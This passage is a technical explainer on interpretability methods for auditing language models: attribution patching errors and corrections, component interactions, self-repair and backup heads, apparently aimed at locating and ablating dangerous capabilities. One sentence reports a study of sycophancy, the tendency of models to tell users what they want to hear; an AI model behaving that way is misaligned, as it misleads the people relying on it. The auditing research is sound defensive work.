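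RelP is a more important omission because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it greatly improved estimates for MLP outputs. Zhang and Wang reduced the median error for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 45.6% to 15.7%, but they used a different model and measure. An auditor who wants to rank whole MLPs can't tell from these results which method is better.

The multi-step correction also found good circuits on the MIB benchmark. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its circuits had a CPR of 1.76 on IOI and 1.33 on multiple choice, higher than Edin and colleagues got by actually patching each edge. These results come from separate studies, but the two studies' scores for edge attribution patching nearly match. The multi-step method may have done better because its remaining errors happen to favour edges that work well together. It approximates the effect of patching each edge, so it can't have estimated that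 effect more accurately than actual patching.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates that look unreliable:

1. Screen: estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Flag: compute R and flag the components above a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix: correct the flagged estimates and leave the others alone.

They tested the flags on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was over 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, R flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). For every 1,000 components, R would raise about 400 flags, of which 144 would be correct and 256 would be false alarms, and it would miss about 18 bad estimates.

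The flags were much more accurate for components outside the group with the smallest effects. Large relative errors matter little to an auditor when the effect is tiny. For example, an estimate of 0.0001 for a neuron whose true effect is 0.0002 is off by 50%, but the absolute error is only 0.0001.

The number of flags is hard to predict. Elsewhere in the paper, the same threshold flags only 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting just those estimates reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively.

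A flag would have caught head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which attribution patching left out of the top 20 on IOI. Its R of 1.32 was well above the threshold. One second-order step raised its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved it up to 12th place. The corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect of 0.765, which a real patch would have measured. Correcting all heads put all of the 20 most important ones in the top 20.

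#### Why a real patch is often the better fix

R and the one-step correction both depend on dᵀHd. An auditor who has computed R exactly for every component can therefore correct every estimate without extra computation, and has no reason to correct only the flagged ones. Flagging saves computation only if the correction takes more work than computing R, as a correction with several steps would.

A Hessian-vector product can also take much longer than a real patch. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per product and 0.009 seconds per patch when they ran patches in batches of 16. In that setup, an auditor could patch about 15 heads in the time it takes to correct the estimate for one.

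A similar problem arose with neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, correcting the estimates for the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer took 132 seconds with four second-order steps, while actually patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds and left no error. Integrated gradients along each neuron's own path has the same weakness.

Zhang and Wang describe a faster version that handles all components at once with one extra backward pass. In Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. But the fast version doesn't isolate the effect of patching one component. The shared product contains every component's change, so each correction also includes the curvature between that component and the others. For the heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined size of these cross terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) was typically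 77 times a head's own curvature.

### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

A real patch gives a component's true effect and shows how wrong its estimate was. Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

For a single prompt, it treats each layer's neurons as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
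2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group, 64 in all. This is the pilot sample.
4. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its true effect, and take the median of these errors.
5. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
6. Use the true effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

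This works because errors on the same prompt tend to share a sign. In about half of the layers and prompts tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors had the same sign.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors can be very large. Suppose five pilot errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and +0.90. Their median, −0.03, is a reasonable correction for a typical neuron, but their mean, +0.16, would make most of the other estimates worse. In Gemma-2-9B on IOI, the median correction reduced the error by 17% compared with patching alone, and the mean correction reduced it by 5%.

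The pilot also has to include neurons with small estimates. Zhang and colleagues tried computing the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, which would have made a pilot unnecessary. On IOI, this nearly doubled the average error compared with making no correction, because those 256 were not representative of the thousands that remained.

#### Gains on single prompts

The baseline used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% less error than this baseline on IOI, 26% less on factual completion and 20% less on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches covered only 1% of a layer's neurons.

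The errors were already small before these gains. In Gemma-2-9B, the total error before any patching was 1.4–1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.7–1.2%. The starting error on factual completion was only 1.8%, which suggests that factual tasks are not always hard for attribution patching. However, these tests used neurons and a different measure from Zhang and Wang's tests of heads.

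The baseline shortlist was already nearly perfect, and Guided-AP did not noticeably improve it. The correction adds the same amount to every unpatched estimate, so it can't change their order from most negative to most positive. It is more useful for reporting effect sizes than for choosing what to ablate next.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy needed. Zhang and colleagues measured how long each method took to reduce the error in Gemma-2-9B to 1%. On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer and the baseline took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 patches and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP didn't reach 1% error with its 256 patches.

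### A large estimate is not a large error

Patching the components with the largest estimates can waste patches if the goal is accurate estimates. The table shows three imaginary heads on two prompts.

| Head | Estimates | True effects | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0, 5.0 | 4.9, 5.1 | −0.1, +0.1 |
| Y | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2, −0.8 | +1.0, −1.0 |
| Z | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | +0.5, +0.5 |

Head X has by far the largest estimates, but patching it removes an error of only 0.1 per prompt, compared with 1.0 for Y. Adding a fixed correction to Y's estimates wouldn't help, because its errors cancel on average. For Z, adding 0.5 fixes both estimates without any further patches. An auditor needs to know how large a component's errors usually are to decide what to patch, and also needs their sign to correct an estimate without patching.

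A single prompt can't provide this information for each component, but earlier prompts from the same task can. In their second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 real patches across 50 calibration prompts for each task and model. They used the errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts and to correct the heads' average effects.

Learning which heads to patch had mixed results. With 16 patches per prompt in Qwen3-8B, the learned choices reduced the error by 12% on IOI but raised it by 20% on factual completion, compared with simply patching the heads with the largest estimates. On factual completion, the largest estimates already had the largest errors, so the simple rule was hard to improve on. These figures include the compute used for calibration, assuming an analysis of 10,000 prompts.

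Choosing heads by their curvature sometimes worked better. Zhang and colleagues also estimated each head's own curvature by giving all the heads' changes random signs and averaging several Hessian-vector products, which tended to cancel the cross terms. With 128 patches per prompt, choosing heads this way reduced the error on factual completion by 31% in Qwen3-8B and 35% in Qwen2.5-7B.

#### Correcting averages

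The largest gains came from correcting estimates of average effects. For each head patched during calibration, Zhang and colleagues added its mean error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, without making any real patches on those prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the calibration patches covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. Using the same patches to estimate the average effects directly gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the estimates.

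This is encouraging for audits of knowledge because it shows that errors on factual tasks can be regular enough to predict. But a correction may not carry over to another task. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because during calibration they patched heads on the prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not match a head's average error. Choosing the calibration patches at random would avoid this bias but use more of them on heads with little effect.

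Calibration is also worthwhile only in analyses with many prompts. Where the correction of averages helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the extra computation. With 100 prompts, using the same computation for more real patches worked better in every comparison, and with 1,000 it worked better in ten of twelve. An auditor with 200 questions about toxins will usually do better to skip the calibration and patch more heads. Some of those patches should go to heads chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking, as in the diagnostic by Kramár and colleagues, to catch any that attribution patching has badly underestimated.

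## Interactions: why separate scores do not predict a joint ablation

Components interact when the effect of ablating one depends on whether the others are intact. If they interact, you can't predict the effect of ablating them together, even from exact measurements of their separate effects. This can happen with as few as two components.

### OR and AND

Suppose components A and B are each on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the normal run, and ablating a component switches it off. In this section, an ablation's effect is the drop in score it causes, so an ablation that lowers the score has a positive effect.

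If either component is enough to produce the right answer, the score is an OR:

Y = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)

Two components can be redundant, like the two heads in the earlier example that can each supply the answer. Ablating either one alone has no effect and each gradient is 0, but ablating both reduces the score to 0.

If the model needs both components, the score is an AND:

Y = AB

Switching off either component now causes a drop of 1, and each gradient is also 1. Switching off both still causes a drop of 1, because the first ablation already removes everything the second could. The table adds a third case, in which each component contributes half.

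| | OR | AND | Y = (A + B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of ablating B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring A alone, with both off at the start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

More accurate measurements of A and B separately would not help predict the joint ablation. Ablating either component alone has an effect of exactly zero both in the OR model and in a model where neither component does anything and Y is always 1. Ablating both lowers Y by 1 in the OR model but has no effect in the other. The second-order correction to attribution patching also misses this difference, because Y curves only when A and B change together, not when A changes alone.

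Testing pairs of components may not be enough. If any one of three components can produce the answer alone, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and only ablating all three does.

The last row of the table shows that starting with both components ablated reverses which interaction a single change can detect. Restoring one input of an OR recovers the whole score, while restoring one input of an AND does nothing. This is why denoising missed the early head in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, which is an AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) traces the difference between noising and denoising to the starting values, which are all 1 for noising and all 0 for denoising. For gradient rankings, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gradients from the normal run find none of the inputs to an OR, and gradients from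 the contrast run find none of the inputs to an AND.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect ANDs where a later head depends on an earlier one, and ORs where redundant heads work in parallel. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they classified connections in the IOI circuit. The inputs to an AND typically came from heads with different roles, while those to an OR almost always came from heads with the same role.

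### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied the OR problem, which they call overdetermination, before transformers were ablated. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. An ablation applies the same test to a component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example to explain how the test can fail. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock was a cause.

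In a case of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Similarly, one component in a network may keep another inactive, so that ablating the first lets the second take over. Mueller expects single ablations to find the first component and miss the second. This assumes that the second is an imperfect replacement. If it were a perfect one, ablating the first would not change the output, and single ablations would miss both.

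Preemption is easier for an auditor to handle than overdetermination, because the auditor can ablate the components already found and test the rest again. With overdetermination, testing components one at a time may not identify any to ablate first.

Mueller also points out that a narrow set of prompts can make unrelated components look redundant. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either is enough to make the model name a country. On questions that contain both kinds of term, ablating one neuron does little. More varied questions, including some with only one kind of term, would show each neuron's effect. An audit that relies on fifty similar questions about toxins could easily miss components this way.

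In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes often just add up. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* has since described a case that comes close. The researchers found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They zeroed almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then tested all 64 subsets of the six. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions for some of these subsets.

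| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six "an" neurons preserves most of the behaviour when it is the only one kept, yet it is dispensable while the other five remain. But in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The "an" result comes from 100 prompts where the group had already passed tests of its importance, so it doesn't show how common such redundancy is.

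The researchers still found the group of "an" neurons using gradient scores, by keeping the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer on each prompt. Real redundancy is rarely as complete as in the OR example, and a small gradient can be enough to put a neuron on such a list.

#### Redundancy created by the score

A pass-or-fail score can make components look redundant when their effects simply add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers ablated a group of 21 heads. In 85.5% of the examples where this changed the answer, ablating a single head would not have been enough to change it. Single ablations still moved the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Each head contributed, and the answer changed only when enough of them were ablated.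 In PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for much of the effect, the share of such examples was only 35.3%.

An auditor who counts correct answers would see an OR relationship here. They should check whether the effects also fail to add up on the logit difference before concluding that the components can replace one another.

### What noising and denoising measure

Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods widely used in epidemiology, divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply it to patching, where the treatment is the switch from the contrast prompt to the normal one, the mediator is the component, and the outcome is the score.

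In a transformer, information can always get around the mediator. The residual stream carries earlier information past every component, and the other heads in a layer add their own outputs in parallel. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call these routes, taken together, the bypass. The mediator and the bypass can each have their normal or their contrast value, which gives four possible runs.

| | Component normal | Component contrast |
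|---|---|---|
| Bypass normal | Y₁₁, the normal run | Y₁₀, noising |
| Bypass contrast | Y₀₁, denoising | Y₀₀, the contrast run |

Later components recompute their outputs in every run. The effects are then

noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

pure effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

and it follows that

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

Denoising measures only the pure indirect effect, while noising measures the natural indirect effect. Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is here called the pure indirect effect. The interaction is how much the bypass changes the component's effect. Interactions can even reverse an effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of stomach infection for younger people and lower it for older ones.

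In the OR example, with B as the bypass, component A has a pure effect of 1 and an interaction of −1, so noising A shows no effect. In the AND example, A has a pure effect of 0 and an interaction of +1, so noising A shows an effect of 1, all from the interaction.

#### When interactions are small

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

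interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. This gives an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts produce similar activations. It is zero if the score is a linear function of the stream over that region, however different the prompts are. As a check, the researchers gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their normal values to their contrast values, and the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

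The formula also shows why correcting a gradient estimate does not remove interactions. The correction's curvature term, ½ dᵀHd, contains the component's own change twice, while the interaction contains that change once and the bypass's change once. The interaction is part of the true effect of noising, so a perfect estimate of that effect would include all of it.

### How far the two rankings disagree

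Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising effects and again by their pure effects. They used real patches for both rankings, so errors in gradient estimates do not affect them. The table gives the rank correlation between the two.

| Task | Model | Contrast prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
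| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | A different year | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | A different year | 0.10 |

The disagreement also occurs among heads that matter. The next table shows some heads from the hand-made IOI map, with effects averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs and ranks out of 144.

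| Head | Class | Noising effect | Pure effect | Interaction | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 12 | 1 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 | 142 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1 | 133 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 2 | 19 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 7 | 62 |
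| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.828 | −0.849 | 0.021 | 143 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but almost all of it disappears when the rest of the circuit is working normally. Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it in the contrast run has no effect, because it marks the repeated name so that the name movers avoid it, and the contrast prompt has no repeated name.

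Head 9.6 is the most worrying case for an audit. It copies the right name to the output, but ablating it raises the score, which puts it third from the bottom, next to the two negative name movers. An auditor looking for components that suppress the right answer would therefore pick out all three. Denoising shows the difference, with a pure effect of +1.085 for head 9.6, compared with −0.849 and −1.614 for the negative name movers.

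Neither ranking is complete. Noising places all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising places only one of them, head 5.5, that high. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Using a contrast prompt very similar to the normal one to avoid interactions can hide components the auditor wants to find. When the contrast prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so those heads carry little information that differs between them.

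#### Benchmarks with few interactions

Researchers often test localisation methods on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, because the program determines exactly which components matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions in 129 of these models. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

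The compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a component and its bypass are therefore usually additive. A method can score very well on these benchmarks without handling interactions, so a high score is weak evidence that it will find the right components in a trained model.

### Joint effects

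Let Y(C) be the score after ablating a set of components C, and let E(C) = Y(∅) − Y(C) be the joint effect, where ∅ means no ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

E(C) = Σ E(M) + Σ I(T)

The first sum is over the single components M in C. The second is over every subset T of C with at least two members, and I(T) is the cross-interaction of that subset:

I(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

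For a pair, this is

I(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

which is the joint effect minus the two single effects. It is +1 for the OR and −1 for the AND. With three components that can each do the job alone, all three pairs have a cross-interaction of 0 and the triple has +1. Each single effect E(M) also splits into a pure effect and an interaction with the bypass, so a joint effect has three kinds of term.

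A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Even accurate measurements of the 26 single effects are not enough to calculate these interactions.

The cross-interactions can be large enough that ablating more heads does less damage. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads also did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because without the circuit those heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two effects, −2.52.

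Large interactions can also cancel, which makes the separate effects look more trustworthy than they are. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) studied copying in GPT-2 small. The model read a random sequence of tokens twice, and the score was how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Wang replaced the outputs of several sets of heads with their averages.

| Heads ablated | Share of copying ability destroyed |
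|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| 24 related heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the 24 related heads | 72.9% |
| Five main induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

The separate effects of head 4.11, the 24 related heads and the five induction heads add up to 76.2%, which is not very far from the true joint effect of 94.7% because two large interactions partly cancel. Head 4.11 and the 24 related heads have a cross-interaction of +57.5 points, and those 25 heads together have one of −39.0 points with the induction heads. An auditor who ablated only head 4.11 and the 24 related heads would have expected 15.4% from adding their separate effects, but found 72.9%.

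Random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer typically destroyed about 2% of the copying ability, so removing many heads at once does not alone explain the damage. In GPT-2 medium, the five main induction heads alone accounted for only 4.7% of the ability, while the group of 47 heads that contained them accounted for 93.4%. Wang discounts the results for GPT-Neo-125M because random sets also destroyed most of the ability in that model.

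Ablated components can interact differently even for closely related behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied several forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one form, ablating ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of ablating each head alone. For two others, the ratios were between 1.27 and 1.48.

### Reading the sign of an interaction

A's interaction with its bypass and its cross-interaction with B have opposite signs for the same structure. An OR gives −1 for the first and +1 for the second, and an AND gives the reverse. The signs differ because the subtractions run in opposite directions. The interaction with the bypass is A's effect with everything else normal, minus its effect with everything else in the contrast state. The cross-interaction is A's effect with B removed, minus its effect with B intact.

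For two components that both help, a positive cross-interaction suggests that they can partly replace each other, and a negative one suggests that one depends on the other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies its information have negative cross-interactions, as expected in a chain. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both positive and negative cross-interactions among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This suggests that the two MLPs also overlap, although earlier work had described the early MLPs mostly as a chain.

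The interaction has a different interpretation if one of the components hurts performance on the task. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is also ablated. The cross-interaction is +0.63, the same sign as for an OR, but the two heads don't replace each other. Instead, about half of the negative name mover's effect on the logit difference depends on the S-inhibition head.

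Papers also disagree about what to call a joint effect that is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compared ablations of attention heads and selected MLP neurons in language models trained for medicine. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell short of the sum by 1.806, or about 24%, and the paper describes the heads and neurons as redundant. Vaidvanathan and colleagues would interpret the same shortfall as a dependency. Either description is possible, because a shortfall can occur when two components make overlapping contributions or when both are parts of one chain. Calling components in a chain "redundant" may mislead an auditor into expecting that one can do the other's job.

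#### A single number for each pair

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that one signed number per pair can't describe how components work together. The proof uses three random bits and a score that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. All three bits are needed to determine the score, and any one or two give no information about it. Some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero. Others give each pair +¼ or −¼, which misrepresents a three-way dependency as three pairwise ones. The proof covers only this example and others like it.

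They also tested all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring head 9.9 changed the logit difference by −0.27 to +0.53, and restoring head 8.6 changed it by +0.32 to +1.82, depending on which of the other nine heads were intact. Pairs of name movers could replace each other in some contexts and reinforced each other in others. An average over contexts would hide this variation, and a measurement in the intact model covers only one context.

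### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interactions and learn from them, not treat them as a nuisance to eliminate. This is persuasive as far as the noising ranking is concerned, since removing the interactions leaves the denoising ranking, which has serious gaps of its own. Their results suggest how an auditor could use the two numbers for each component:

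- A large pure effect with a negative interaction means that the component can do the job but matters less in the intact model. It should stay on the shortlist and be part of joint ablations, even if ablating it alone does little.
- A pure effect near zero with a large positive interaction means that the component works only with others. Ablating it alone may be enough to remove the behaviour, but its score will depend heavily on the contrast prompt.
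- A negative pure effect is better evidence of suppression than a rise in the score after noising, as head 9.6 shows.

Measuring both numbers takes about twice as many runs as measuring one, which is still far fewer than testing every pair of heads.

However, the interaction with the bypass doesn't show which other components are involved. Backup head 10.10 has an interaction of −0.368, but its effect is about the same whether or not the name movers are ablated, so it doesn't seem to be standing in for them. The pure effect also varies a lot across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

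The signs were easy to interpret in IOI partly because earlier researchers had already used joint ablations to work out what each head does. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interactions does not replace that work, and they expect the signs to be harder to interpret where a capability is spread over many components without clearly distinct roles.

The method also needs a contrast prompt, because if the auditor replaces activations with zeros or averages, no input corresponds to the ablated state and the pure effect is undefined. The auditor can still measure cross-interactions with any replacement value. As an alternative that needs no matched prompts, Mueller suggests ablating components where they are active and injecting high activations where they are not.

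#### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues build one set of connections by noising and another of the same size by denoising. They label connections found only by noising as AND, label those found only by denoising as OR, and treat those in both sets as additive. With attribution patching, this procedure takes one extra backward pass per prompt pair.

The labels were checked on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for ANDs, and clearly more for additive connections. For ORs, removing one did very little. Ablating the combined noising and denoising set also damaged the model more than ablating a set of equal size found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for gradient rankings. However, the labels depend on where the auditor cuts off each ranking. If the noising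 set is much larger than the denoising set, some additive connections will look like ANDs.

Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that each gate leads straight to the output. Gates that feed other gates can defeat both directions at once. Suppose a model has two complete routes to a dangerous answer, one that needs A and B and another that needs C and D:

Y = 1 − (1 − AB)(1 − CD)

Ablating any one component in the normal run leaves the other route working, and restoring any one component in the contrast run completes neither route. All eight effects and all eight gradients are zero, so every interaction with the bypass is zero too. To remove the capability, the auditor has to ablate one component from each route, and only the four pairs that combine A or B with C or D do that. If the four components were heads in Llama-3.1-8B, there would be 523,776 possible pairs, and the single-component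 scores would not help the auditor find those four.

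## Backup components that matter only after another is removed

The model with two routes to a dangerous answer is much easier to search if the auditor already knows one of its parts. Ablating A breaks the first route and leaves Y = CD, so ablating C or D now lowers the score by 1, though it had no effect in the intact model.

When a component of a trained model is ablated, later components often change their outputs and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues came across it in the IOI study, when they ablated the name movers and found other heads copying the name instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found it when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts, and named it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) then looked for it when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text.

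They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own term in the final residual stream adds to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. In Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text, ablating many heads had less effect than their direct effects would suggest. The amount of repair varied so much between tokens that no fixed percentage described it. Ablating a head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

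Self-repair can therefore hide both a component and its backup. The component looks unimportant when ablated because backups compensate for it, and a backup looks unimportant when ablated alone because the first component still works. Rushing and Nanda think this is less of a problem for finding circuits than it sounds, since repair is usually partial and the most important components have far larger effects than others. But they add that repair may be complete on a narrow set of prompts, such as an auditor might use.

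### Causes of self-repair

Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes this factor to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so ablating the head shortens the stream. S/S′ is then above 1, which amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later head or MLP compensated for the ablation.

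Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

A second cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons are responsible on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so an auditor could not prevent the repair by ablating a short,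 fixed list of neurons.

True backups are the third cause. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it also removes the signal that prompts it. If that head were ablated, the signal would stay in the residual stream and a later head would respond to it. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. However, they note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

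### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoAx, a method for finding backup components. It starts from a primary set S of components that the auditor already believes carry the behaviour.

1. Run the model normally and save its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and save the logits, z_u.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the logits, z_S.
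4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set and save the logits, z_(S,u).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew:

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_(S,u)) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E measures the size of a change v in the logits. For one prompt it is

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability of token i in the normal run and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. The method then averages E over prompts. In other words, E is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves E at zero, as it should, because that doesn't alter the model's predictions. The measure needs neither a gradient nor a known right answer.

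The subtraction in step 5 separates backups from components that always matter, because a head with the same large effect in both states has a growth of zero. The growth combines every interaction between the candidate and the primary set into one number, including interactions that appear only after the auditor ablates several primary components.

For each prompt, the method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. In GPT-2 small, with three heads in the primary set and 141 candidates, that makes 284 runs per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B with 200 prompts would take about 409,000 runs, twice as many as patching every head once. Gong and colleagues measured a run time of six minutes on one graphics card for that model with 48 prompts. If the auditor later enlarges the primary set, only steps 3 to 5 need repeating.

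### Why the usual scores can't identify a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their proof constructs a model with the output

Y = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is ablated, and b is the backup's activation. This is the earlier OR, written differently. A third component, n, is active but doesn't affect the output.

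| | Backup b | Irrelevant component n |
|---|---|---|
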